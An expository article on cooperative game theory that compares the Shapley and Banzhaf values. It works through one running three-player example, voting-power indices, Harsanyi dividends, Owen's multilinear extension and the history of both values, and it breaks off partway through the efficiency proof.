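# The Shapley and Banzhaf values: two ways to share out what a coalition earns

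## What is a coalitional game, and what does it mean to split its payoff?

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two rules from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain through binding agreements. Each rule uses what every possible group of players could earn to assign one number to each player. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. The Banzhaf value is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who used a version of it in the 1960s to measure the power of voters. Economists use such rules to share out costs and revenues, and political scientists use them to study voting bodies.

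Both rules apply to a coalitional game, which consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N. The players may be people, firms, parties or stretches of road. Each subset is a coalition, and v(S) is its worth, the amount its members can obtain by themselves. The empty coalition has worth 0. The set N of all players is the grand coalition, and its worth v(N) is the total to be shared.

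The model specifies what each coalition earns but, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in their lecture slides *Coalitional Game Theory*, not how its members choose their actions or coordinate them. It also assumes that payoff is transferable, meaning that the members can divide the coalition's worth among themselves in any way they like, which money makes possible. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, set out the conditions for describing each coalition by a single number. The players must measure their gains on a common scale and be able to transfer them freely. A further condition concerns threats, because Shapley took v(S) to be what the coalition S can secure whatever the outsiders do. This figure is too low if the outsiders could do their worst only by badly harming themselves, as when a neighbour can flood the coalition's field only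 by flooding his own. Shapley thought that many economic situations meet these conditions, at least to a first approximation.

### Marginal contributions and efficiency

A value is a rule that assigns one number to each player in every game. The numbers need not add up to v(N). A value is called efficient if they do in every game.

Sources differ on whether a rule for splitting the payoff must be efficient, meaning that the shares add up to exactly the worth of the grand coalition. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* requires this of any solution of a game. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) defines a value as any function from games and players to numbers, and treats efficiency as a property that only some values have. Only this looser definition includes the Banzhaf value, whose shares usually don't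 add up to the worth of the grand coalition.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when the player joins. If S is a coalition without player i, then i's marginal contribution to S is v(S with i) − v(S). In a game with n players, each player could join 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, counting the empty one, and so has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions. A null player adds nothing to any coalition. A dummy player adds to every coalition the same amount that he or she earns alone. For example, a dummy player who earns 10 alone raises the worth of any coalition by 10 on joining it. A null player is therefore a dummy player who earns 0 alone.

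The examples from here on use the following three-player game. A, B and C each earn 0 alone. A and B together earn 60, A and C earn 30, B and C earn 0, and all three together earn 120. Each player can join four coalitions of the other players, counting the empty one, so there are twelve marginal contributions in all.

| Player | Joins nobody | Joins one other player | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
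| A | 0 | 60 (joining B), 30 (joining C) | 120 |
| B | 0 | 60 (joining A), 0 (joining C) | 90 |
| C | 0 | 30 (joining A), 0 (joining B) | 60 |

For instance, the 90 for B is the 120 that all three earn together minus the 30 that A and C earn without B. A is indispensable because no coalition without A earns anything. B and C are not interchangeable, since B adds 60 when joining A alone and C adds only 30. B also adds more than C when joining last. None of the three is a null or dummy player.

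### Two obvious rules, and why they fail

The three players have 120 to divide, which is too little to pay each of them what the group would lose if that player left. This loss is the player's last contribution to the grand coalition. The right-hand column of the table lists it as 120 for A, 90 for B and 60 for C, or 270 in all.

The same thing happens in other games. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the extreme case in which the grand coalition earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns 0. If any one player left, the group would lose the whole 1, so n players have claims of 1 each on a total of 1. Shapley's 1967 paper contains a more realistic case, in which a landlord owns a cornfield that landless peasants can work. A peasant's last contribution is the extra corn that one more labourer brings in when all the others are already at work. The landlord's last contribution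 is the entire crop, because nobody can grow anything without the field. If the landlord is paid that much, nothing remains for the peasants, however productive they are.

The rule can also pay out too little. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that last contributions do not in general sum to v(N), so paying them is either infeasible or inefficient. In the three-person vote described below, they sum to zero.

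Equal division avoids the problem by construction. It gives A, B and C 40 each, for a total of 120. But it uses only the total, v(N), and ignores what smaller coalitions can earn, so it would give them 40 each in any other game with the same total. Suppose A and B could earn the full 120 without C, and every other coalition except the grand coalition earned 0. C would then be a null player, adding nothing to any coalition, but would still get 40.

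Equal division shares out the whole total but ignores what each player adds. Paying players their last contributions takes this into account, but the payments don't add up to the total. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are each a weighted average of all of a player's marginal contributions, not just the last.

### Unanimity games and dividends

Breaking the game into unanimity games shows where the surplus claims of 150 in the example come from. For a nonempty set T of players, the unanimity game on T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other coalition. In the unanimity game on {A, B}, AB and ABC are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Neither A nor B can earn anything without the other, and C is a null player.

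Every coalitional game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. The number that goes with the set T is the dividend of T, written d(T); the literature calls it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. Since the unanimity game on T contributes to v(S) only when S contains T, the worth of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the nonempty coalitions inside it, itself included:

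v(S) = sum of d(T) over all nonempty T contained in S.

Kępczyński and Skibski describe the dividend as the additional value that a coalition creates beyond what its subcoalitions can obtain. That description is also the recipe for computing it, working from small coalitions to large ones. The dividend of a single player is that player's stand-alone worth. The dividend of any larger coalition is its worth less the dividends of all the smaller nonempty coalitions inside it. For the example:

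| Coalition | Worth | Dividends already inside it | Its own dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | none | 0 |
| AB | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AC | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC | 120 | 60 + 30 + 0 = 90 | 30 |

The game is therefore 60 times the unanimity game on AB, plus 30 times the one on AC, plus 30 times the one on ABC. These dividends are the only ones that work, because each step of the calculation had only one possible result. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) expresses this in linear algebra by stating that the games on a fixed set of n players form a space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1, and that the unanimity games, one for each nonempty coalition, are a basis of it. A game's dividends therefore describe it completely.

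A coalition's worth can differ from its dividend, as a highway example shows. Shan and Chu (2026), in *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*, study how the operators of a highway's segments should share the tolls from trips that cross several segments. The segments are the players. Here a coalition's worth is the revenue from every route that lies wholly within it, and its dividend is the revenue from routes that use exactly its segments. One of their examples has three segments, with a dividend of 60 for one pair, 30 for another and 0 for everything else. All three segments together are worth 90, but their dividend is 0 because all the revenue comes from routes that use only two segments.

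The running example adds one more source of income to that game. A is the middle segment of a three-segment road, with B and C at either end. Trips over B and A bring in 60, trips over A and C bring in 30, and trips along the whole road bring in another 30. B and C earn nothing as a pair because every trip between them must cross A.

When a player leaves the grand coalition, the group loses the dividend of every coalition that player belonged to. Paying each player their last contribution therefore gives every dividend in full to each member of the coalition that produces it. This counts the 60 of AB twice, the 30 of AC twice and the 30 of ABC three times, which gives the excessive total of 120 + 60 + 90 = 270. An efficient rule must pay out a total of 60 + 30 + 30 = 120, the sum of the dividends, which always equals v(N).

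Dividends can be negative. Kępczyński and Skibski give the smallest case, in which two players are each worth 1 alone and only 1 together, like two people with keys to the same door. Each player alone has a dividend of 1, so the pair's dividend is 1 − 2 = −1, which corrects for counting the same achievement twice. A dummy player neither duplicates nor enhances what others do, so every coalition of two or more that includes one has dividend 0.

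### Simple games and swings

The Banzhaf value began in the study of voting, which calls for a narrower kind of game. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, defined simple games as those in which each coalition either wins outright or is powerless. A winning coalition has worth 1 and a losing coalition has worth 0. In a vote, it is usually assumed that adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose.

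In a simple game a marginal contribution can only be 0 or 1. It is 1 when a player's joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and such a case is a swing. Take three voters, P, Q and R, who decide by majority. Any two of them win, and so do all three. P can join four coalitions:

- nobody, which leaves P alone and losing;
- Q, which turns a loss into a win;
- R, which also turns a loss into a win;
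- Q and R, who have already won.

P therefore has two swings, and by symmetry so do Q and R. Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that the Banzhaf index, which is the Banzhaf value applied to simple games, depends on this count.

A party's share of the swings can be very different from its share of the votes. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a chamber and a motion needs 51 votes, any two parties can pass it and no party can do so alone. This is the same as the three-voter majority game, so the party with 2 seats has as many swings as each party with 49. If the parties instead hold 60, 25 and 15 seats, the largest can pass a motion alone and the other two are null players.

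The majority game is also a case in which the last contributions add up to less than the total. When all three voters agree, any one of them can leave and the other two still win, so every last contribution is 0 and the rule would pay out nothing from a total of 1. Each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1, and the grand coalition has a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. The rule pays every dividend in full to each member of its coalition, so the pairs contribute 6 to the payout and the grand coalition contributes −6.

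### Dividing a sum and valuing a position

One purpose of a value is to divide a sum fairly, though some games, such as votes, may have no money to divide. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, compare a rule that picks one payoff for each player to a judge or arbitrator who recommends how the members of a coalition should divide its worth. In the running example, the arbitrator must recommend how to divide 120 among A, B and C.

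The other purpose is to tell a player what a position in the game is worth. Someone thinking of buying B's place before the three have agreed on anything needs such a figure. Shapley started from this purpose in his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*. He observed that game theory assumes players can evaluate every prospect that might come their way, and that one would like to include having to play a game among those prospects. Hart similarly calls the value an advance evaluation of the payoffs a player can expect, and compares it to the utility of a gamble.

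The same formula can be used both to measure a player's contribution and to divide the payoff. Shapley's 1967 paper introduces the value as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random, and a few pages later calls the resulting split of the landlord's crop a "fair division". Game theorists disagree about whether numbers used to divide the payoff have to add up to v(N).

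## How does each value average a player's marginal contributions?

A player's marginal contribution usually varies from one coalition to the next. In the running example, A's marginal contributions are 0, 60, 30 and 120. Averaging them requires choosing a weight for each. The Shapley value uses the weights that result if the players arrive one at a time in random order, while the Banzhaf value uses those that result if each of the other players tosses a coin to decide whether to take part.

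### The Shapley value: arrival in random order

Imagine that the players enter a room one by one, with all n! possible orders equally likely. On arrival, each player receives his or her marginal contribution to the group already in the room. In his 1967 paper Shapley defined a player's value as the expected amount of this payment. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
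|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The Shapley value of the game is therefore 55 for A, 40 for B and 25 for C, which comes to 120 in all.

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since 11 players can arrive in nearly 40 million orders. But many orders lead to the same payment. A receives 120 for arriving last whether B or C came first, because the payment depends only on who is already in the room. It is enough to count how many orders bring player i to each coalition S. Let S have s members. Player i joins exactly this coalition when the s members of S arrive first, then i, and then the remaining n − s − 1 players. The members of S can arrive in s! different orders and the latecomers in (n − s − 1)! orders, so s!(n −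 s − 1)! of the n! orders bring i to S. Dividing by n! gives the weight of the coalition:

Shapley value of i = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. A's value is then 0/3 + 60/6 + 30/6 + 120/3 = 55, as before. With 11 players, each player's sum has 1,024 terms.

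Shapley derived the value from axioms in 1953, and in 1967 he offered the random order of arrivals as a convenient form for calculation. The arrivals can also be read as a bargaining model, in which the grand coalition forms in random order and each newcomer demands his or her marginal contribution in return for joining. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, call it a mistake to think that the value rests on this model. It would also be an odd account of real bargaining, because A would have to accept nothing for arriving first, although no coalition without A earns anything.

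In voting, the random order is easier to interpret literally. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a motion that gathers support one voter at a time, starting with the most enthusiastic. The pivotal voter is the one whose support first gives the motion the majority it needs. This voter is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the motion needs, and so the most likely to win concessions on its details. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to simple games, is a voter's chance of being pivotal when all orders are equally likely. In the three-voter majority game, the second voter to arrive is always pivotal, so P, Q and R each have an index of 1/3.

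Napel also gives a version without a procession. Suppose each voter has a favourite policy on a line, such as a tax rate, and these favourites are independent draws from the same distribution. Under majority rule, the only policy that no other can defeat is the middle voter's favourite, counting votes by weight. Sorting the voters along the line puts them in random order, and the middle voter is the pivotal one. A voter's index is therefore the chance of getting exactly their favourite policy.

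### The Banzhaf value: equal weight for every coalition

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions. Each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that the player could join has the same weight:

Banzhaf value of i = [1/2ⁿ⁻¹] × sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

In the example each player has four marginal contributions, so each counts for a quarter:

- A: (0 + 60 + 30 + 120)/4 = 52.5
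- B: (0 + 60 + 0 + 90)/4 = 37.5
- C: (0 + 30 + 0 + 60)/4 = 22.5

The three shares add up to 112.5, not 120. The formula averages each player's contributions separately and doesn't require the averages to add up to the total. The shares can also add up to more than the total. In the three-voter majority game, P has two swings among the four coalitions of the others, so P's Banzhaf value is 2/4 = 1/2. Q and R also have a value of 1/2, so the three values add up to 3/2, although the grand coalition is worth only 1.

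Suppose each of the other players joins or stays out on the toss of a fair coin. Every coalition of them is then equally likely, so the Banzhaf value, which weights these coalitions equally, is the player's expected marginal contribution to the coalition that forms. For a simple game, this is the probability that the player has a swing.

Napel points out that the coin-toss model leaves out any common bias for or against a proposal, and any tendency of some voters to vote alike. Its defenders reply that they want to measure the voting rules, not the voters. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, argued that nobody can say in advance which combinations of votes will occur most often or matter most, so the most a legislature or a judge can do is check that the system gives each voter the same number of chances to change the outcome. He accepted that a Republican in a solidly Democratic state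 has little real influence, but attributed this to how citizens choose to vote, not to the rules.

This is a good argument for leaving out facts about particular voters, but a weaker one for weighting coalitions equally, because the Shapley–Shubik index leaves out the same facts and weights orders equally instead.

### How the weights depend on coalition size

Each value is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that add up to 1 and are equal for coalitions of the same size. A dummy player who adds 10 to every coalition therefore receives 10 under either value. The two values differ in how much weight they give to each coalition size.

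In a random order, player i is equally likely to arrive in each of the n positions, and so to find 0, 1, 2 or any number up to n − 1 players already there. Each size thus has probability 1/n, and all coalitions of that size share it equally. Under the Banzhaf value the number of players already present is the number of heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is usually close to half. With three players the difference is small:

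| Size of coalition joined | Number of such coalitions | Shapley weight of each | Shapley weight of the size | Banzhaf weight of each | Banzhaf weight of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With 11 players it is large. Each row of the next table except the last covers two sizes with equal weights. The figures are for each size separately.

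| Size of coalition joined | Number of such coalitions | Shapley weight of each | Shapley weight of the size | Banzhaf weight of each | Banzhaf weight of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 | 1/11 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 1/110 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 1.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 1/495 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 4.4% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 1/1,320 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 11.7% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 1/2,310 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 20.5% |
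| 5 | 252 | 1/2,772 | 9.1% | 1/1,024 | 24.6% |

In a game with eleven players, the coalitions a player can join that have four, five or six members carry about 66% of the weight in the Banzhaf value and 27% in the Shapley value. The player's contribution on joining all ten others counts about 93 times as much in the Shapley value as in the Banzhaf value.

For example, the marginal contribution of the landlord in Shapley's 1967 paper is whatever crop the peasants already present can grow on his field. Since every number of peasants is equally likely to precede him in a random order, his Shapley value is the average of the crops that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all the peasants could grow. If there are ten peasants and the harvest, worth 110, needs at least eight of them and is lost with fewer, his Shapley value is 110 × 3/11 = 30, because three of the eleven possible numbers of peasants are large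 enough. His Banzhaf value is only about 6, since ten coin tosses seldom give eight or more heads. If three peasants are enough to save the harvest, his Shapley value is 80 and his Banzhaf value about 104. The two values differ because the Banzhaf value depends heavily on what about half the peasants can grow, instead of weighting every number of peasants equally.

Napel's example shows the same effect in a simple game with five voters, who have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and need 51 to pass a motion. The table gives the share of coalitions of each size in which a voter has a swing.

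| Voter | Joins 0 | Joins 1 | Joins 2 | Joins 3 | Joins 4 | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 votes | 0 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 11/16 ≈ 0.69 |
| 20 votes | 0 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 5/16 ≈ 0.31 |
| 15 votes (each) | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |

The Shapley–Shubik index is the average of the five fractions in a voter's row. For the largest voter, this is (0 + 1/4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.45. The Banzhaf index is the voter's total number of swings divided by 16, the number of coalitions the voter could join. No voter can pass a motion alone, and any four can pass one without the fifth, so the two outer columns are all zeros. These columns carry two fifths of the weight in the Shapley–Shubik index but only one eighth in the Banzhaf index.

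### How each value shares out a dividend

Breaking a game into unanimity games gives a quicker way to compute both values. When two games are added together, each player's marginal contributions add too, and so do their weighted averages. To find a player's value in the whole game, we can therefore take the player's value in the unanimity game on each set T, multiply it by the dividend d(T), and add the results over all sets T.

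Let T have t members. Players outside T add nothing and receive nothing. A member of T adds 1 when the other t − 1 members are already present, and otherwise 0. In a random order, the player must arrive last among the members of T, which has probability 1/t because each member is equally likely to be last. Under the Banzhaf value, the other t − 1 members must all have tossed heads, which has probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, prove the second result by counting. The n − t players outside T may be present or absent in any combination, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions without the player contain all the other members of T.

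Each member of T thus receives d(T)/t under the Shapley value and d(T)/2ᵗ⁻¹ under the Banzhaf value. In the running example this gives:

| | Dividend | Each member's part, Shapley | Each member's part, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| AC | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| ABC | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |

A belongs to all three coalitions and receives 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 under the Shapley value and 30 + 15 + 7.5 = 52.5 under the Banzhaf value. B belongs to AB and ABC and receives 40 and 37.5 respectively. C belongs to AC and ABC and receives 25 and 22.5. On the highway, both values split the tolls from a trip over two segments equally between the two operators, and they differ only on trips along the whole road.

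The two rules agree when t is 1 or 2, because 1/t and 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ are then equal. The values are therefore the same in every two-player game, and in any larger game where only single players and pairs have dividends. If nobody drove the whole length of the highway, both would pay A 45, B 30 and C 15. As coalitions grow, each member's share of the dividend shrinks much faster under the Banzhaf value. In a coalition of ten, each member receives a tenth of the dividend under the Shapley value and 1/512 under the Banzhaf value.

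When a dividend is negative, a player is better off with a smaller share of it. In the three-voter majority game, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the grand coalition has a dividend of −2. P belongs to two pairs and receives 1/2 from each under both values, for a total of 1. The Shapley value then subtracts a third of 2, leaving 1/3, while the Banzhaf value subtracts a quarter of 2, leaving 1/2.

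If the same three voters had to agree unanimously, the grand coalition would have a dividend of 1 and every other coalition would have a dividend of 0. Each voter's Shapley–Shubik index would still be 1/3, but the Banzhaf index would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover use this contrast to argue against the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. A voter seems to have less power when their vote decides the outcome less often, yet the Shapley–Shubik index is the same under both rules. The objection has force when the index is meant to measure a voter's influence, but not when it is meant to divide a fixed prize among three interchangeable people.

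Ryzák and Kroupa apply the sharing rules to a network in which people rate how far they trust one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A coalition's worth is the sum of the ratings among its members plus, for each member, the lowest rating they get from anyone outside. The ratings among members produce dividends only for pairs, so both values split each rating equally between its giver and its receiver.

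The outside ratings produce dividends for larger coalitions. When the ratings that one person gets are arranged from lowest to highest, a small rise in the r-th increases the dividend of a coalition of r players and lowers that of a coalition of r + 1 players by the same amount. Through this part of the game, the person therefore gains 1/r − 1/(r + 1) of the rise under the Shapley value, and 1/2ʳ⁻¹ − 1/2ʳ = 1/2ʳ of it under the Banzhaf value. These shares are 1/6 and 1/4 for the second-lowest rating, and 1/110 and 1/1,024 for the tenth-lowest.

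### Owen's multilinear extension

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to derive both values from a single function. Let each player join a coalition independently, A with probability a, B with probability b and C with probability c. The expected worth of the coalition that results is the multilinear extension of the game. A dividend counts towards this worth only if all the members of its coalition join, so in the running example the function is

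f(a, b, c) = 60ab + 30ac + 30abc.

When every probability is 0 or 1, it is certain who joins, and f is the worth of the coalition they form. For instance, f(1, 1, 0) = 60, the worth of AB. For probabilities in between, f interpolates between the coalitions' worths. It is called multilinear because it is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed.

Because of this linearity, the derivative of f with respect to a is the expected worth when A is certain to join minus the expected worth when A is certain to stay out. This is A's expected marginal contribution, 60b + 30c + 30bc. If the other two players each join with probability p, a player's expected marginal contribution is 90p + 30p² for A, 60p + 30p² for B and 30p + 30p² for C.

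Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is this derivative at the midpoint, where every player joins with probability 1/2. The Shapley value is its average over all p from 0 to 1. On that interval the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, whereas at the midpoint p² is only 1/4:

| Player | Expected contribution at p | At p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | Average over p from 0 to 1 (Shapley) |
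|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90p + 30p² | 45 + 7.5 = 52.5 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| B | 60p + 30p² | 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| C | 30p + 30p² | 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 | 15 + 10 = 25 |

Suppose every player arrives at a random moment between noon and one o'clock, independently of the others, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If A arrives when a fraction p of the hour has passed, each of the others is already there with probability p, so A's expected payment is the expected contribution at p. Since A is equally likely to arrive at any moment, A's overall expected payment, which is the Shapley value, is the average over p. The dividend rules also follow, because a member of T finds the other t − 1 members present with probability pᵗ⁻¹, which is 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ at p = 1/2 and 1/t on average.

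If a player's expected contribution rises in a straight line as p grows, its average equals its height at the midpoint, p = 1/2, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree. The Shapley value is larger if the curve bends upwards throughout, as it does for A, B and C, and the Banzhaf value is larger if it bends downwards throughout. For example, a voter in the three-voter majority game has a swing when exactly one of the other two is in favour, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This curve bends downwards. It peaks at the midpoint, where it equals 1/2, the Banzhaf value, and its average is 1/3, the Shapley value.

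Napel credits the mathematician Philip Straffin with a second way to get the Banzhaf value from random probabilities. Suppose a voter's probability of supporting a proposal is itself unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. If all voters share one unknown probability, the result is the Shapley–Shubik index. If each voter has a separate one, the result is the Banzhaf index, because each voter then supports the proposal half the time on average, independently of the rest. Two voters who share a probability vote the same way two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for two voters with separate probabilities.

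Felsenthal and Machover object that voters who share a probability behave like clones, so this derivation of the Shapley–Shubik index already relies on an assumption about how people vote. The objection is fair, but independence is also an assumption. A shared probability may be more realistic when a proposal's merits sway everyone in the same direction.

The choice can even change which of two voters comes out as the more powerful. Napel notes that this cannot happen in a weighted vote, where the two indices never rank a pair of voters in opposite ways. But he gives an example with eight voters in two chambers, both of which must approve a motion. In the first chamber each of four members has one vote and two votes are enough. In the second chamber one member has two votes, three members have one each, and a motion needs three. Compare an ordinary member of the first chamber with a one-vote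 member of the second:

| Probability of a swing | Member of first chamber | One-vote member of second chamber |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/4 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| p = 1/2 (Banzhaf index) | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| p = 3/4 | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| Average over all p (Shapley–Shubik index) | 0.093 | 0.105 |

When support for a motion is widespread, the first chamber almost always has more than the two votes it needs, so one member's vote seldom changes the result. The second chamber needs three of five votes, so its result is more often in doubt. The Banzhaf index measures power only when opinion is evenly balanced, and there a member of the first chamber is slightly ahead. The Shapley–Shubik index also includes popular motions, which put a member of the second chamber ahead overall.

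Owen used the extension to derive a theorem about compound games, in which each player of one game is a group that plays its own game. His example was the American electoral college. A simpler example has nine voters in three districts of three, where each district votes by majority and the majority of districts wins. When every voter is in favour with probability 1/2, so is every district, and the district-level game is also at its midpoint. A voter then has probability 1/2 of swinging the district, and the district has probability 1/2 of swinging the outcome. The voter changes the final result when both happen, so the voter's Banzhaf index is the product, 1/4.

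### Where the two values came from

Shapley introduced his value in a 1951 research memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, where he derived it from three axioms. In 1954 he and the economist Martin Shubik applied it to voting, and this version is called the Shapley–Shubik index.

By then the other line of work had already begun, unnoticed. Felsenthal and Machover trace it to Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry. In 1946, soon after the founding of the United Nations, Penrose asked how nations of different sizes should vote in a world assembly. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. In the three-voter majority game, P is on the losing side only when both others disagree, so P wins with probability 3/4 and has a power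 of 1/4. That is half of P's Banzhaf index, and the same relation holds for every voter under any voting rule of this kind. In a 1952 book, Penrose doubled his measure, which made it identical to the Banzhaf index.

Felsenthal and Machover found hardly any mention of Penrose in the main literature on voting power before the late 1990s. They suspect that the Cold War removed the reason to read him by ending hopes of a world government.

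John Banzhaf came to the subject from law. In the early 1960s, the US Supreme Court ruled that each person's vote should count as equally as possible, and some legislatures hoped to comply by giving representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf argued in a 1965 article on weighted voting that this does not work, because representatives' power is not proportional to their number of votes. County boards in New York State, such as Nassau County's, used weighted voting. New York's highest court took up his argument and required two counties to support their plans with computer analyses of voting power.

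Banzhaf developed his measure gradually. Felsenthal and Machover show that in his 1965 article he only counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome, and that he expressly declined to say how likely any combination was. He therefore had no reason to count them all equally. He called all combinations equally possible in 1966 and equally likely in 1968. In the 1968 article, he also defined voting power as the fraction of all combinations in which a voter could change the result. By this measure, a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere in the country in presidential elections.

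In 1965 Banzhaf rejected the rival index because he thought its assumptions about how legislatures work were unreasonable, but by 1968 he described the two techniques as essentially similar. He reported a prediction by Shapley and others that the two would give much the same results for large numbers of voters. Felsenthal and Machover agree that this holds under certain conditions, but point out that it fails when a few voters hold large blocs of votes and the rest are very numerous and each have very little weight.

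The sociologist James Coleman independently arrived at a related measure in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a RAND paper that came out in print in 1971. He observed that most votes decide whether a group will act, not how to divide a prize among the winners, and he separated a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Under a unanimity rule with three members, only one combination of votes passes a motion, and each member can block it, so the power to prevent action is 1. The other seven combinations fail, and each member can turn only one of them into a success by switching sides, so the power to initiate action is 1/7. The Banzhaf index, 1/4, is the harmonic mean of these two powers.

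Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman all studied voting. Owen's 1975 paper turned their measure into a value for all coalitional games, since the derivative of the multilinear extension exists whatever the coalitions are worth. Roth (1977), in *A note on values and multilinear extensions*, gave axioms for a class of values related to the extension, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, pointed to formally equivalent theories in fields as different as sociology and electrical engineering.

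## Why do Shapley shares add up to the total when Banzhaf shares do not?

In the running example, A, B and C earn 120 together. Their Shapley shares of 55, 40 and 25 add up to 120, but their Banzhaf shares of 52.5, 37.5 and 22.5 add up to only 112.5.

### Adding up within one order of arrival

Suppose the players arrive in the order A, C, B. A receives v(A) = 0, C receives v(AC) − v(A) = 30, and B receives v(ABC) − v(AC) = 90. The sum of these payments adds and subtracts v(A) and v(AC) once each, which leaves v(ABC) = 120.

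The same cancellation, known as telescoping, happens in every order and every game, because each newcomer's payment is measured from the worth the coalition reached when the previous player joined. The payments therefore total exactly v(N) in every order, so the average total over all orders is also v(N). This average is the sum of the Shapley shares.

The Banzhaf value averages each player's contributions without placing the players in a common order. The closest equivalent is for A, B and C to toss fair coins at the same time, with each player joining the coalition on heads. For each result, we compare the coalition's worth with and without each player, regardless of that player's own toss. The average of these differences is the player's Banzhaf value, because every combination of the other players is equally likely.

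| Who tosses heads | Difference A makes | Difference B makes | Difference C makes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A and B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| A and C | 30 | 90 | 30 | 150 |
| B and C | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| All three | 120 | 90 | 60 | 270 |
| Average | 52.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 112.5 |

When A and B toss heads and C tosses tails, A and B each get credit for the whole 60 they earn together, since neither earns anything without the other. C gets credit for the further 60 that C would add by joining. Nothing makes these credits add up to a fixed total, so their sum ranges from 0 to 270 depending on the tosses.

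### Following one coalition through the sum

Another proof tracks the worth of a single coalition S. Every marginal contribution is a difference between two worths. The worth v(S) enters with a plus sign when a member completes S by joining the rest of it, and with a minus sign when an outsider joins S. Let w(s) be the weight that a value gives to joining a coalition of s players. Each of the s members of S can complete it by joining a coalition of s − 1 players, and each of the n − s outsiders can join S itself. The sum of all the shares therefore contains v(S) multiplied by

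s × w(s − 1) − (n − s) × w(s).

The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its multiplier is n × w(n − 1).

The Shapley weight w(s) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. With this weight, both products in the formula equal s!(n − s)!/n!, so the multiplier is 0 for every coalition smaller than N. For N itself, the multiplier is n × (n − 1)!/n! = 1. The shares therefore add up to v(N), whatever the smaller coalitions are worth.

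The Banzhaf weight is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for every size, which gives the multiplier

(2s − n)/2ⁿ⁻¹.

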